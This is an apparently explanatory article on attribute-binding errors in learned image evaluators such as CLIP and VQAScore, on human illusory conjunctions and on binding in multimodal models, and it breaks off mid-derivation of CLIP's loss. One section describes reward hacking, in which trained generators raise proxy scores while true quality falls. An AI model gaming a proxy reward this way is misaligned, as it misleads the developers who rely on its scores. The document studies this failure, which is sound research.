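# Attribute binding failures in learned evaluators and how optimizers exploit them

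## What attribute binding is and why a score can miss it

Attribute binding is the assignment of each property in a scene or text to the object that has it. A binding error occurs when the right objects and properties are present but wrongly paired. For example, an image generator given the prompt "a red cube and a blue sphere" might produce a blue cube and a red sphere. A swapped image or caption keeps every object and property of the original and changes only the pairing.

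Human judgement of generated images is slow and expensive, so developers often use an evaluator instead. An evaluator is a learned model whose score is used to rank or select images, or to train the generator. Some evaluators give the correct image and the swapped image nearly the same score. A procedure that relies on such a score will not favour the correct image, however many images it compares.

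### Features and objects

An attribute is a property of an object, such as its colour, size or material. In *Is CLIP ideal?*, Kang, Song and colleagues (2025) use roughly this definition. In *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) treat an object as a set of features, so the red cube is the set containing "red" and "cube". They add that whether something is a feature or an object depends on the level of description. For example, "human" can be a feature in one analysis and an object in another.

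Huang and colleagues describe a scene with two lists of zeros and ones. The feature code has one entry per feature, which is 1 if that feature occurs anywhere in the scene. The object code has one entry per possible object, which is 1 if that combination of features is there. In this framework, binding means specifying the object code. For the features red, blue, cube and sphere, the correct image and the swapped image both have the feature code (1, 1, 1, 1). If the possible objects are listed as red cube, red sphere, blue cube and blue sphere, the object code is (1, 0, 0, 1) for the correct image and (0, 1, 1, 0) for the swapped one. The object code determines the feature code, but the reverse fails as soon as a scene has two objects.

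The difficulty is older than image generators. *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks* (Greff, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber, 2020) illustrates it with a network that represents colours and shapes separately, so a red apple and a green pear produce the same activity as a green apple and a red pear. Researchers call this the superposition catastrophe, and the paper traces a simple form of it to Frank Rosenblatt's work in 1961. People make a related mistake, called an illusory conjunction, when they perceive an object that combines features of different real objects.

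### A score that adds up features

The simplest evaluator with this weakness adds up credit for each feature in the prompt:

S(image) = w(red)·[red present] + w(cube)·[cube present] + w(blue)·[blue present] + w(sphere)·[sphere present]

Each bracket is 1 if its feature appears anywhere in the image and 0 if it does not, and each w is that feature's weight. The correct image and the swapped image both score w(red) + w(cube) + w(blue) + w(sphere). They would still score the same if we changed the weights, or replaced the sum with a product or a neural network that takes only the four brackets as input. A score that depends only on which features are present, and not on how they combine, is a bag-of-features score. Its smallest component is the presence check, which passes when a named feature appears anywhere in the output.

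A presence check still rules out some wrong images. Suppose a prompt names n different objects, each in its own colour, and every image contains all n objects, each in one of the n colours. There are nⁿ ways to colour the objects. A presence check on the colours rejects every image that is missing a colour, which leaves n! (n factorial) pairings, one of which is correct.

| Objects and colours (n) | Possible colourings (nⁿ) | Colourings with every colour present (n!) | Correct colourings |
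|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 27 | 6 | 1 |
| 4 | 256 | 24 | 1 |

If all pairings were equally common, a random pick from the images that pass would therefore be right one time in 2, 6 or 24. These numbers count the pairings that the score does not distinguish. They are not predicted error rates, because generators do not produce pairings at random. The count is lower when a prompt repeats a colour. For example, "a red cube, a red cone and a blue sphere" has three distinct pairings, not six.

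The score is also the same whether some or all of the objects have the wrong colour. With four objects, there are 23 wrong pairings. Six have two objects in the right colour, eight have one, and nine have none, but all 23 get the full score.

If the n! pairings for n objects are equally likely, someone who knows the feature code still lacks log₂(n!) bits of information about the scene. That is 1 bit for two objects, about 2.6 for three and about 4.6 for four. Huang and colleagues define conditional binding information as the information a representation adds about the object code once the feature code is known. It is zero for a bag-of-features score.

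### Two kinds of image evaluator

How closely a real evaluator resembles a sum of presence checks depends partly on how it combines the image and the text. Most evaluators use one of two designs.

A contrastive model turns the image into one vector and the text into another, and compares the two. The best-known is CLIP, which Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. CLIP encodes images and texts with separate networks and scores a pair by the cosine similarity of its two vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. During training, CLIP receives a batch of N matching pairs and computes the similarity of all N × N combinations. The training raises the similarity of the N real pairs and lowers that of the N² − N mismatched ones.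 CLIP's batch size of 32,768 gives more than a billion mismatches per batch, but few of them are likely to pair an image with a swapped version of its caption.

Developers who use CLIP to judge a generated image usually report CLIPScore, which is based on the cosine similarity between the image's vector and the prompt's vector. Separate networks produce the two vectors without exchanging information, so the score can reflect which attribute belongs to which object only if both vectors encode that pairing in compatible ways.

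In practice, which attribute belongs to which object seems to have little effect on how CLIP compares an image with a caption. Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022), in *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words*, gave the problem its usual name, with examples such as "the black jacket and the blue sky" against "the blue jacket and the black sky". Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *CLIP Behaves Like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-Modally but Not Uni-Modally*, ran the two-caption test on synthetic scenes. The model had to give the correct caption a higher similarity than the swapped one, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. CLIP chose correctly 56% of the time on CLEVR, a set of rendered scenes of simple coloured shapes, and 51% and 50% of the time on two sets of animal scenes. The bag-of-features score is therefore a good approximation of CLIP on this test.

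Image generators built on CLIP can have the same problem. *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents* (2022), the DALL-E 2 paper, reports that the system often mixed up the colours of two objects when it reconstructed an image from its CLIP vector. The paper hypothesizes that the vector does not explicitly bind attributes to objects.

A multimodal language model takes an image as input and answers in text, so a developer can simply put a question to it. Lin, Pathak and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation*, proposed a score of this kind called VQAScore. They insert the prompt into the template "Does this figure show '{text}'? Please answer yes or no." and take the model's probability of answering "Yes" as the score:

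VQAScore(image, text) = P("Yes" | image, question)

This design is still current: *DEPICT* (2026), a more recent method for scoring text-to-image alignment, uses the same question for one of its components.

Here the model processes the image and the whole sentence together before answering, so it can in principle check whether the cube is the red object. In many such models, though, the image comes first and the question cannot change how the model encodes it. Lin and colleagues built their own version, CLIP-FlanT5, so that the image and question can each influence how the model encodes the other.

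The wording of the question also determines whether the same model checks for presence or binding. "Is the cube red?" tests binding, whereas "Is there a cube?" and "Is anything red?" check only for presence, and a perfect model would answer yes to both for the swapped image.

### Ranking, filtering and training

The policy is the model whose outputs the evaluator scores. An optimizer is any procedure that raises the evaluator's score, whether or not it changes the policy.

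The simplest optimizer is best-of-N sampling, which generates N images for one prompt from different random starting points and keeps the one with the highest score. *Flash-BoN* (Rawal, Shirkavand and colleagues, 2026) defines this as choosing the image y that maximizes V(y, x) for the prompt x, where V is the verifier, the paper's term for an evaluator used in selection. It keeps V separate from E, the metric used to measure final quality, because a system that selects and grades with the same model can look better than it is.

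Rawal and colleagues also had a multimodal model score each image from 1 to 10. More than 80% of prompts ended with a tie for the top score, and for roughly 30% of prompts at least 20 images shared it. They put the ties down to noisy scoring and a coarse scale, and did not test binding. But when a correct image ties with a swapped one, the choice between them is likewise left to chance.

Evaluators also filter training data. According to *Filter Like You Test* (2025), the image-text pairs in the large web datasets LAION-400M and LAION-5B were selected mainly by CLIP similarity. A standard baseline in DataComp, a benchmark for data selection, keeps the 30% of pairs with the highest CLIP scores, and *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?* (2026) still uses it for comparison. To the extent that CLIP works as a bag-of-features score, a photograph whose caption mixes up two colours passes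 such a filter about as easily as one with an accurate caption.

In reinforcement learning, the score serves as a reward, and training makes the policy more likely to produce high-scoring outputs. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained the image generator Janus-Pro this way against several rewards, including a human preference model, an object detector and a multimodal model that judges whether the image matches the prompt.

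This is where reward hacking can occur. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition. Reward hacking occurs when optimizing a proxy reward leads to poor performance on the true reward, which measures what the designer wants. A proxy is unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected true reward. This condition is very demanding because, across all stochastic policies, two reward functions can meet it only if one of them is constant. The paper also found that designers usually can't get a safe proxy by overlooking fine distinctions between outcomes.

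*Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines poor performance as a true reward below that of a base policy. In its traffic example, the proxy is average speed and the base policy is typical human driving. The optimized vehicles block the on-ramps so that highway traffic flows freely. This raises average speed, but the cars on the ramps stand still and the true reward falls below that of the human drivers. Here, "reward hacking" is used slightly more broadly, for any case in which the measured score rises while the quality it stands for stalls or falls.

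A swapped image is not in itself evidence of reward hacking. Generators make binding errors even without an optimizer, and a pure bag-of-features score rates the swapped image the same as the correct one. In reward hacking, training would raise the score by producing more images that contain a cube, a sphere, red and blue, while the share of images with the correct pairing stayed flat or fell. A fall becomes likely when the score also rewards something that tends to accompany the wrong pairing.

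### Errors that resemble binding errors

An image can fail its prompt in several other ways, and a presence check catches only some of them.

| Image for "a red cube and a blue sphere" | Error | Do all presence checks pass? |
|---|---|---|
| Blue cube, red sphere | Binding | Yes |
| Red cube only | Missing object | No |
| Green cube, blue sphere | Wrong attribute | No |
| Two red cubes, blue sphere | Wrong count | Yes |
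| Red cube to the right of the sphere, when the prompt asked for the left | Wrong spatial relation | Yes |
| Red cube and blue sphere, badly distorted | Poor image quality | Yes |

Some benchmarks measure binding separately from other skills. GenEval, a widely used test of image generators, has six categories, which *Normalizing Trajectory Models* (2026) lists as single object, two objects, counting, colours, position and colour attribution. Only colour attribution, which requires the right colour on each of several objects, tests binding in the sense used here. *Infinity and Beyond* (2025) describes T2I-CompBench++ as separating colour, shape and texture binding from spatial relations and counting.

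The term "attribute binding" is often used more loosely than that. *Think, Plan, Paint* (2026) evaluates it by having a multimodal model grade one object at a time from 1 to 4. A grade of 1 means the object is absent, 2 means it is present without the requested attribute, and 3 and 4 mean the attribute is mostly or fully right. The swapped image gets a 2 for the cube and a 2 for the sphere, so the rubric does penalize the swap. But a green cube also gets a 2, and an average over many prompts doesn't show whether the generator swapped colours, invented them or left objects out.

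*SANEval* (2026) has the same ambiguity. In one example, the prompt asks for a yellow peach and a lime ceiling, and the image has the peach but no ceiling. The missing ceiling counts as zero, so the "attribute binding" score is 0.5, although no color in the image is paired with the wrong object.

Image quality is also separate from attribute binding. Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of images, each with one clean image and one with visible distortions such as warped objects, and checked which image each reward scored higher. The object detector gave both images the same score in 143 pairs, and the multimodal judge did so in 149. Training against such rewards produced distorted images with high scores, which is good evidence of reward hacking but not evidence about binding.

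*MultiBind* (Tian, Mao and colleagues, 2026) separates the types of failure most carefully. It tested six image generators on scenes with two to four people, giving each generator reference pictures of the people and a long prompt describing each of them. It then measured whether each generated person resembled the right original and whether they had moved closer to one of the others. In drift, a person loses their own features without taking on anyone else's. In a swap, two or more people exchange features. In blending, one person takes on features of several people, and in dominance, one person's features spread to everybody.

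Qwen-Image-Edit-2511 swapped clothing and general appearance in 22.9% of its images, while Nano Banana Pro did so in 2.0%. A single error rate would group Seedream 4.5 with HunyuanImage-3.0, but the two failed differently on faces. Seedream 4.5 blended faces in 53.7% of images. HunyuanImage-3.0 did so in only 15.8%, but mostly because it failed to preserve the faces in the first place (45.6% of them had drifted).

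These errors involve identity as well as attributes, and the reference pictures make the task different from following a text prompt. They still show how little an overall score can reveal about pairing. Seedream 4.5 ranked second of the six models on CLIP similarity between the generated image and the real photograph, with 0.85 to Nano Banana Pro's 0.87, but its rate of face blending was more than twice as high.

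## Illusory conjunctions in people and in multimodal models

Psychologists studied binding errors in people long before image generators existed, and researchers have since given versions of the psychologists' tests to multimodal language models. In one test, visual search, a person looks for one object among many. In another, a person sees several objects for a fraction of a second and then describes one, and the experimenter checks whether the description includes features of the others.

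### Feature integration theory

Both tests are closely tied to feature integration theory, which Treisman and Gelade (1980) set out in *A Feature-Integration Theory of Attention*. In this theory, the visual system first registers features such as colour, orientation and movement automatically and across the whole scene at once. It then attends to one location at a time and joins the features there into an object. Before that happens, a person may have registered red, blue, a cube and a sphere, but not which colour goes with which shape. The early stage therefore produces something like a feature code, which attention turns into an object code.

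People never see a shape without a colour, even in parts of a scene they are ignoring. Treisman and Gelade therefore assumed that the visual system combines features even without attention. It uses knowledge and context where it can, so people are unlikely to see a blue sun in a yellow sky. Where these don't help, it may pair features at random, producing an illusory conjunction.

The theory predicts that someone looking for anything red should find it about as quickly among thirty objects as among five, because the visual system registers red everywhere at once. But someone looking for a vertical red line among horizontal red lines and vertical green ones should have to check the objects one by one, because each of the target's features also occurs in some of the distractors (the other objects).

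To test this, Treisman and Gelade had six people search cards with 1, 5, 15 or 30 coloured letters. The distractors were always brown Ts and green Xs. In one condition, the target was any blue letter or any S, so a single feature was enough to identify it. In the other condition, the target was a green T, which shares its colour with the Xs and its shape with the Ts.

Search times for the green T rose linearly with the number of letters, at a rate that implies people took about 60 milliseconds to check each letter. When a blue letter or an S was present, each extra letter added only 3.1 milliseconds. The slope for cards with a green T was 0.43 times the slope for cards without one, close to the one half we would expect if people check letters one at a time and stop at the target, since on average they find it about halfway through.

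In a 1977 experiment that resembles a test with swapped images, Treisman asked people whether pairs of displays matched. They often answered "same" when the only difference was that two objects had exchanged colours or shapes. Even when they answered correctly, an exchange added a constant amount to their response time. Treisman and Gelade took this as a sign that people check which features are present separately from how those features are combined.

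### Illusory conjunctions in brief displays

If attention joins features, people who can't attend to each object in turn should sometimes join the wrong ones. Treisman and Schmidt (1982) tested this in *Illusory Conjunctions in the Perception of Objects*. Henderson and McClelland (2020), who later revised the theory in *Intrusions into the shadow of attention*, describe one of the experiments. Participants briefly saw four shapes in two rows, with a black digit on either side. Each shape was a circle or a triangle, filled or hollow, large or small, and each was a different colour. A cue then marked where one of the shapes had been. Participants first reported the digits, which were their priority and were included to make them spread their attention over the whole display, and then described the shape at the cue. In a later, similar experiment, the displays lasted 92 milliseconds on average.

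Treisman and Schmidt distinguished conjunction errors, in which a participant reports a feature that belonged to another shape in the display, from feature errors, in which the reported feature was nowhere in the display. They inferred illusory conjunctions only when conjunction errors outnumbered feature errors. This happened in several experiments with the digit task but not in an experiment without it.

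Conjunction errors have to be compared with feature errors because people guess. Suppose a display contains two letters in different colours, chosen from four. Someone who identifies the target letter but misses its colour will guess right a quarter of the time, name the other letter's colour (a conjunction error) a quarter of the time, and name an absent colour (a feature error) half the time. Guessing therefore produces one conjunction error for every two feature errors. If a participant makes 20 conjunction errors and 10 feature errors, guessing accounts for about 5 of the 20, and the other 15 are probably illusory conjunctions. Henderson and McClelland used this correction in their experiments.

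The right correction for guessing depends on the display. If the display shows four of six possible colours, a random guess will match another object's colour three times in six and an absent colour two times in six. Conjunction errors would then outnumber feature errors even if everyone were guessing.

### Evidence from Balint's syndrome

Some people with brain damage make binding errors without any time pressure. Balint's syndrome follows damage to both parietal lobes. Patients have difficulty locating objects and reaching for them, and often see only one object at a time. Robertson and colleagues (1997), in *The Interaction of Spatial and Object Pathways*, studied a patient, RM. When they showed him two letters in different colours, he often reported the shape of one with the colour of the other. He did this even when looking directly at one of the letters and given as long as ten seconds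 to answer.

According to *A world unglued*, a review of research on the inability to see several objects at once, RM was also very poor at reporting where items were on a screen. This fits the theory that the visual system joins features by their shared location, since someone who loses track of location should then also lose track of which features belong together.

*Seeing without a Scene* describes a subtler error by another patient, who said an opaque yellow plastic pitcher looked like a "pitcher of lemonade". She had the object and the colour right, but took the yellow to be the colour of a liquid inside a clear pitcher. The colour did not come from another object, so this is a failure to assign a property correctly but not an exchange between two objects.

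Treisman connected such cases to her idea of object files. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Mind in a Bind*, she explains that people set up one of these temporary representations when something appears at a particular place and time, and update it if the object moves or changes. The patient she describes could see only one object at a time but identified it perfectly well.

There are few of these cases, and the damage affects several abilities at once. They support a link between binding and the sense of where things are, but they are weaker evidence that attention itself joins features. Treccani (2018), in *The Neuropsychology of Feature Binding and Conscious Perception*, accepts that the theory has serious limitations but argues that it remains a powerful way to interpret such disorders.

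### Objections to the human evidence

In *Illusory conjunctions*, Navon and Ehrlich (1995) questioned whether inattention caused the errors that Treisman and Schmidt found. The conditions with and without the digit task also differed in how certain participants were of the target's location, how long they saw the display and how soon they reported what they saw. Any of these differences might explain why the effect disappeared without the digit task.

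Navon and Ehrlich removed these differences. Their participants looked for a probe item among three stimuli, and some also had to compare two digits. Conjunction errors outnumbered feature errors to the same extent with and without the digit task. Navon and Ehrlich concluded that the excess follows from the nature of the two types of error and is not evidence about how people integrate features. Their other results suggested that processes after perception, such as memory, affected performance more than perception did.

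In *Effect of feature similarity on illusory conjunctions*, Ivry and Prinzmetal (1991) asked twelve students to compare two digits and then report the colour of a target letter, an X or a T, that appeared next to an O or an S. The letters could be red, orange, green or blue. Students more often reported the neighbouring letter's colour instead when it was similar to the target's, as with blue and green. Some of these reports were probably errors in perceiving the colour itself, since a green letter can look blue in a brief display even if nothing else is blue. But in two further experiments the effect persisted even when participants identified the features almost perfectly.

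Feature integration theory doesn't predict that similar colours are easier to misplace than different ones. If the visual system processes location separately from features, as Treisman and Gelade assumed, the similarity of the colours should make no difference. Treisman and Schmidt found no effect of similarity, but they tested whether two objects exchange colours more often when they have the same shape, size and filling, not when their colours are similar.

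Henderson and McClelland argue that researchers have mixed up two effects. Most illusory conjunctions in the literature involve neighbouring objects, and most or all of these may be explained by crowding, in which objects that are close together make each other harder to perceive. In one study of neighbouring letters, people made these errors whether the display lasted 150 milliseconds or 15 seconds, and whether or not they had a second task. A smaller group of experiments, including Treisman and Schmidt's, found illusory conjunctions between objects too far apart for crowding, sometimes on opposite sides of the display.

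Henderson and McClelland focused on these distant cases, which are hard to produce. Several of their first attempts yielded no illusory conjunctions. They succeeded only after closely copying a 1989 experiment by Cohen and Ivry, in which people report two digits and then a coloured letter, while a second coloured letter acts as a distractor. Cohen and Ivry had found that the errors occurred mainly when both letters lay between the digits, which fits the idea that features mix within the attended region.

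With 18 participants and 216 trials each, Henderson and McClelland found instead that errors were common when the target letter lay next to a digit, on the side nearer the centre of gaze. The position of the other letter hardly mattered. They propose that attention to a digit casts a "shadow" towards the centre of gaze, where a letter gets less processing and colour from elsewhere in the display can intrude.

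They also tested whether the errors come from memory, since participants normally report the letter last. When participants always reported the letter first, the illusory conjunctions disappeared. When a cue after the display told them what to report first, reporting the letter first reduced the errors but did not eliminate them. Memory therefore seems to explain the errors only in part.

In the search experiment, people take longer to find a combination of features than a single feature. This result does not depend on how one classifies errors, so these objections largely do not affect it. The claim that unattended features float freely and recombine at random is less secure. Kristjánsson (2020) describes the theory as "sometimes supported, and sometimes corrected", but still remarkably influential.

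### Visual search in multimodal models

Campbell, Rane and colleagues (2024) adapted these methods to test GPT-4v, GPT-4o, Gemini Ultra 1.5 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 in *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models Through the Lens of the Binding Problem*. Much stronger models have since replaced all four, so the results are historical, but they remain the most direct comparison with the human experiments.

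In the search tests, each image had 4 to 50 distractors, and half also had a target. For the single-feature search, the model had to say whether there was a green shape among red circles. For the conjunction search, it had to say whether there was a green L among red Ls and green Ts. Each search used 1,000 images, and the versions with three-dimensional spheres and cubes used the same number again.

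All four models were perfect at the single-feature search, regardless of the number of distractors. In the conjunction search, they were right about 90% of the time with five objects, and accuracy fell substantially as the number of objects grew.

Finding a green shape among red ones only requires checking whether green is present. In the conjunction search, green and L are both present whether or not the image has a green L, so a bag-of-features score would be right 50% of the time. The models were right 90% of the time, so they were clearly doing more than checking for features, but they became less reliable as the number of objects grew. An evaluator built on such a model could judge pairings of color and shape well in an image with two objects but badly in one with thirty.

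The single-feature search is an imperfect control because its targets always differed from the distractors in colour, whereas the conjunction search also required the model to tell an L from a T or a sphere from a cube. Treisman and Gelade had included a shape, the letter S, among their single-feature targets. Because there was no search for shape alone here, some of the drop might reflect trouble recognizing shapes rather than trouble with binding.

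Campbell and colleagues also asked models to count up to 20 objects. Accuracy was very high for one to five objects and dropped sharply at six, close to the limit on how many items people can count at a glance. The models did best when every object had its own colour and shape, and worst when all the objects were identical. Campbell and colleagues attribute this to interference between similar objects. But swapping attributes between identical objects changes nothing, so miscounting them is not a binding error in the sense used here.

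### Feature triplets

Campbell and colleagues then measured how much the features in a scene overlap. They defined a feature triplet as three objects in which one pair shares a feature and another pair shares a different feature. Their example is a green X, a green triangle and a yellow triangle. A viewer who loses track of which color goes with which shape can report a yellow X that isn't there.

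If no two objects in a scene are identical, we can count the triplets as follows. For each object, let c be the number of objects with its colour and s the number with its shape, including the object itself. Then

number of triplets = sum over all objects of (c − 1)(s − 1)

In the example, the green triangle has c = 2 and s = 2, so it contributes 1. The green X has s = 1 and the yellow triangle has c = 1, so each contributes 0, and the total is 1.

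| Scene | Objects | Feature triplets |
|---|---|---|
| Red cube, blue sphere | 2 | 0 |
| Green X, green triangle, yellow triangle | 3 | 1 |
| Every combination of 2 colours and 2 shapes | 4 | 4 |
| Every combination of 3 colours and 3 shapes | 9 | 36 |
| 9 objects, each with its own colour and shape | 9 | 0 |

The models had to describe each scene's 8 to 15 objects. They made more errors in scenes with more triplets and in scenes with more objects. Campbell and colleagues also asked four image generators, including DALL-E 3, to draw scenes from descriptions, and had people check the results. The generators, too, made more errors as the number of triplets rose.

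Binding errors can occur without triplets. A red cube and a blue sphere form no triplet, but their colours can still be swapped. The triplet count is better understood as a measure of how much the objects have in common.

A more serious gap is that errors were measured by edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn the model's list into the correct one. This measure treats a yellow X, which recombines features of the scene, the same as a purple X, whose colour is absent from the scene. Separating conjunction errors from feature errors, as Treisman and Schmidt did, would have distinguished them. The rise with triplets is good evidence that shared features cause errors, but less direct evidence that models see illusory conjunctions.

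Another experiment shows that dividing up a scene can help. Campbell and colleagues gave the models 200 puzzles, each with three pairs of objects, shown either in a single image or with one image per pair. Using separate images raised the share of puzzles in which GPT-4v identified all the features from 85% to 100%, and GPT-4o's share from 97% to 100%. Claude Sonnet 3.5 already scored 100% with a single image, so the difficulty varied a good deal between models even in 2024.

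One explanation for binding errors is the way the models represent objects. A model could in theory have a separate code for each combination, such as "red square" or "green circle", but ten colours and ten shapes would then require 100 codes. A compositional code needs only 20 features, which it reuses for every object, and what the model learns about red triangles carries over to other red things. But when several objects use the same features at once, the model must track which features belong together. On this account, binding errors are a sign that the model has a compositional code.

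### Spatial tags

*Visual symbolic mechanisms* (Assouel, Campbell and Webb, 2025) investigates how Qwen2-VL-7B, a small open multimodal model, keeps track of objects internally. Like others of its kind, the model divides an image into patches and processes them through a series of layers. Each layer has many attention heads, which determine how strongly one part of the input influences another.

The model saw a grid of coloured shapes and an unfinished caption that described all the objects but one, and had to describe the remaining object. Assouel and colleagues found that the model first matched the descriptions in the caption to positions in the image. Attention heads in layers 18 to 21 then computed the position of the remaining object, and heads in layers 21 to 27 used that position to retrieve the object's colour and shape. The model's internal codes for positions, which Assouel and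 colleagues call position IDs, mark where an object is regardless of what it looks like.

To test whether the model uses these tags, they showed it four objects in a two-by-two grid and asked for the colour of one of the shapes. They then altered the model's internal representations so that two objects swapped position tags but kept their own features. If retrieval depends on the tags, the model should now make a binding error and give the other object's colour. The intervention was 93% to 99% effective in layers 21 to 28, depending on the pair of positions, and far less effective in earlier layers.

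The position IDs also help explain errors that researchers did not induce. Assouel and colleagues compared scenes whose objects had mostly distinct features with scenes whose objects shared a few colours and shapes. With nine objects, the distinct-feature scenes had 0 feature triplets and the shared-feature scenes had 36. When objects shared features, the position IDs were weaker and accuracy was lower. To try to repair these errors, they replaced the model's internal state at layer 18 with an average taken from distinct-feature scenes in which the missing object was in the same position.

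| Grid | Distinct features | Shared features | Shared features, after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 (9 objects) | 99% | 89% | 94% |
| 4 × 4 (16 objects) | 79% | 59% | 70% |

The repair recovered about half of the lost accuracy, which is causal evidence that weak position tags contribute to the errors. But even with the repair, which effectively directs the model to the right location, shared features still lowered accuracy by 5 percentage points in the smaller grid and 9 in the larger one. Some of the errors must therefore have another cause, perhaps in the later step that retrieves the features. Assouel and colleagues studied only one model in detail and don't know why shared features weaken the tags.

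### Overlapping codes and pointing

To look for the source of the interference, Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *Binding Visual Features Point by Point*, showed Qwen2.5-VL-7B single letters in every combination of four colours and four shapes, and measured the similarity between the model's internal codes for the 16 combinations. The codes for a red L and a red T should be partly similar if the model uses a compositional code, but no more similar than those for a red L and a blue H if it uses a separate code for each combination.

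The measured similarities correlated at 0.93 with the compositional pattern and at 0.63 with the separate-code pattern. We would expect the 0.63 even if the model had no separate codes, because the two patterns resemble each other. In both, each object is most similar to itself, and if objects that share one of their two features count as half similar, the patterns correlate at 0.63. The compositional pattern also fitted better in two other models, though its fit was weaker in Gemma-3-12B (0.62 against 0.46).

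Next, they measured where the model's attention goes during a search. Each image had one target and 49 distractors, divided about evenly among those with the target's colour, those with its shape and those with neither. Among the distractors, those that shared a feature with the target drew most of the attention. When the target is a green T, for example, the model attends to green Ls and red Ts, as the overlap between their codes and the target's would predict.

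They tested a remedy that makes the model deal with one object at a time. They trained one version of Qwen2.5-VL to go through the objects in turn, giving each one's coordinates and then its shape and colour, and to answer only at the end. They trained another version to answer immediately. Both learned from 2,000 scenes, each with 50 objects and at most one target.

Both versions were nearly perfect on new images with one target, but only the pointing version stayed accurate when there were more. Extra targets should make the search easier, so the version that answered immediately had probably learned a statistical shortcut instead of searching. The test targets were colour-letter combinations that had not been targets in training, which makes the pointing version's success more convincing.

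The counting results are weaker evidence about binding, though they look even more dramatic. After training on images with at most 10 objects, the version that answered immediately scored 0% on larger counts, while the pointing version did well on counts of 11 to 15. But the pointing format numbers each object, so the model can copy its final answer from the last number. With real photographs, both versions had trouble even with counts seen in training.

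Haputhanthri and colleagues also trained control versions that wrote dots in place of coordinates, or gave the coordinates after the description. Neither did as well as the version that gave the coordinates first, so the benefit doesn't come just from writing more text before answering. This may also explain why the models in the 2024 search tests did badly even though they were told to describe each shape before answering, since they listed the objects without having to locate them first. Treisman and Gelade had similarly predicted that people must locate a combination of features before they can identify it.

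The paper's claim that pointing eliminates binding errors holds for simple artificial scenes and for models trained on the task. Haputhanthri and colleagues acknowledge that their method, which needs a worked example of pointing for every training image, is unlikely to be feasible for a broad range of tasks.

### Where leading models stand

The best models of late 2026 rarely fail on easy visual questions, but their failures are still unpredictable. In November, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) at Google published *Humanity's First Exam*, a benchmark of 544 questions that most people find easy, arranged in groups of four close variants. One question asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. To answer correctly (green, yellow, white, blue and blue), a model must match colours to letters. Several models from different companies got it wrong.

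The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When they had to be right every time, across repeated tries and variants of a question, their average fell to 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) identifies the top scorer as GPT-6.2 Astra. The stricter measure is arguably more relevant for an evaluator that scores thousands of images, because an optimizer benefits from any wrong image that occasionally gets a high score.

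Visual perception errors accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and letting models reason for longer helped much less with perception than with text. The 73% includes all perceptual mistakes, such as miscounting, so it isn't a rate of binding errors. The overall scores also aren't typical of ordinary use, because Kelly and colleagues built the exam from questions that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong at least once in four tries.

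Two other recent benchmarks find that perception is a weak point. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) classified 8,573 failures by 24 models on tasks that call for visual intuition. It attributes 53% to perception, 41% to inferring things that the image doesn't show directly, and only 5% to abstract reasoning. The perceptual errors involve properties such as size, geometry and orientation, so most are not binding errors. On tasks that five or more models failed, a median of 80% of the failing models failed for the same reason. If this also holds for judging generated images, having several models vote would correct fewer mistakes than if they failed for different reasons. *HumanSightBench* (2026), with 2,876 questions in seven categories of perception, finds consistent weaknesses on tasks that people do easily.

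Together, these results make it likely that leading models still make some binding errors, especially in crowded scenes, but they don't show how many. Repeating the conjunction search and the triplet test on current models would be easy and would give a much better estimate.

### How far the analogy holds

The clearest similarity between people and models is that both can detect a single feature regardless of how many objects there are, but have more trouble finding a combination of features as distractors are added. Location also seems to matter for both. RM lost track of where things were and mixed up their colours, and Qwen2-VL makes more mistakes when its position tags are weak.

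The human and model studies measured different things. Treisman and Gelade told people to avoid errors and measured how much longer they took as objects were added. Campbell and colleagues could not get comparable response times from the models, so they measured accuracy. People still found the green T, but the models gave wrong answers. The models are better compared with people who have to answer quickly, because those people also become less accurate as objects are added.

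The effect of shared features also differs somewhat between people and models. Models make more errors when objects have colours and shapes in common. Treisman and Schmidt found that people were no more likely to exchange the colours of two objects that matched in shape, size and filling than those of two that differed. Ivry and Prinzmetal did find an effect of similarity, but it was between the colours themselves, such as green and blue. Nobody seems to have run the triplet test on people under time pressure, a test that would settle whether people and models show the same pattern.

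The word "attention" also has different meanings in the two fields. In feature integration theory, it is a limited resource that a person directs to one place at a time. In a multimodal model, it is a set of weights that many heads compute over all the patches at once. Haputhanthri and colleagues showed that the two can resemble each other. When Molmo, a model trained to point, lists the objects in an image, its attention weights concentrate on one object after another, even though training did not directly supervise those weights. This sequence occurs as the model writes out coordinates, so it is absent when a model answers immediately.

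A related difference matters more for evaluators. A healthy person who is unsure whether the cube is red can look again, and almost always gets it right. Multimodal models have no time limit on viewing, yet those of 2024 still failed on crowded images that they could process in full. More reasoning in text did not do for them what a second look does for a person. An evaluator that has to judge which attributes belong to which objects in a complex scene will probably do better if it locates each object before describing it, though the evidence so far comes mainly from coloured letters and shapes.

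## Why image-text similarity scores lose the pairing

CLIP's score can reflect which colour belongs to which shape only if its image and text vectors record the pairing in compatible ways. Its training does little to make the two encoders do this.

### The contrastive loss

Suppose a training batch contains N images and their N captions. Let s_ij be the cosine similarity between image i and caption j, and let k be a scale factor that CLIP learns during training, up to a limit of 100. The loss for image i is

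L_i = −ln [ exp(k·s_ii) / (exp(k·s_i1) + exp(k·s_i2) + … + exp(k·s_iN)) ]

The fraction in brackets is the probability the model assigns to the right caption out of the N in the batch. CLIP computes the same loss for each caption over the N images and averages all the losses. Captions outside the batch don't affect the loss.

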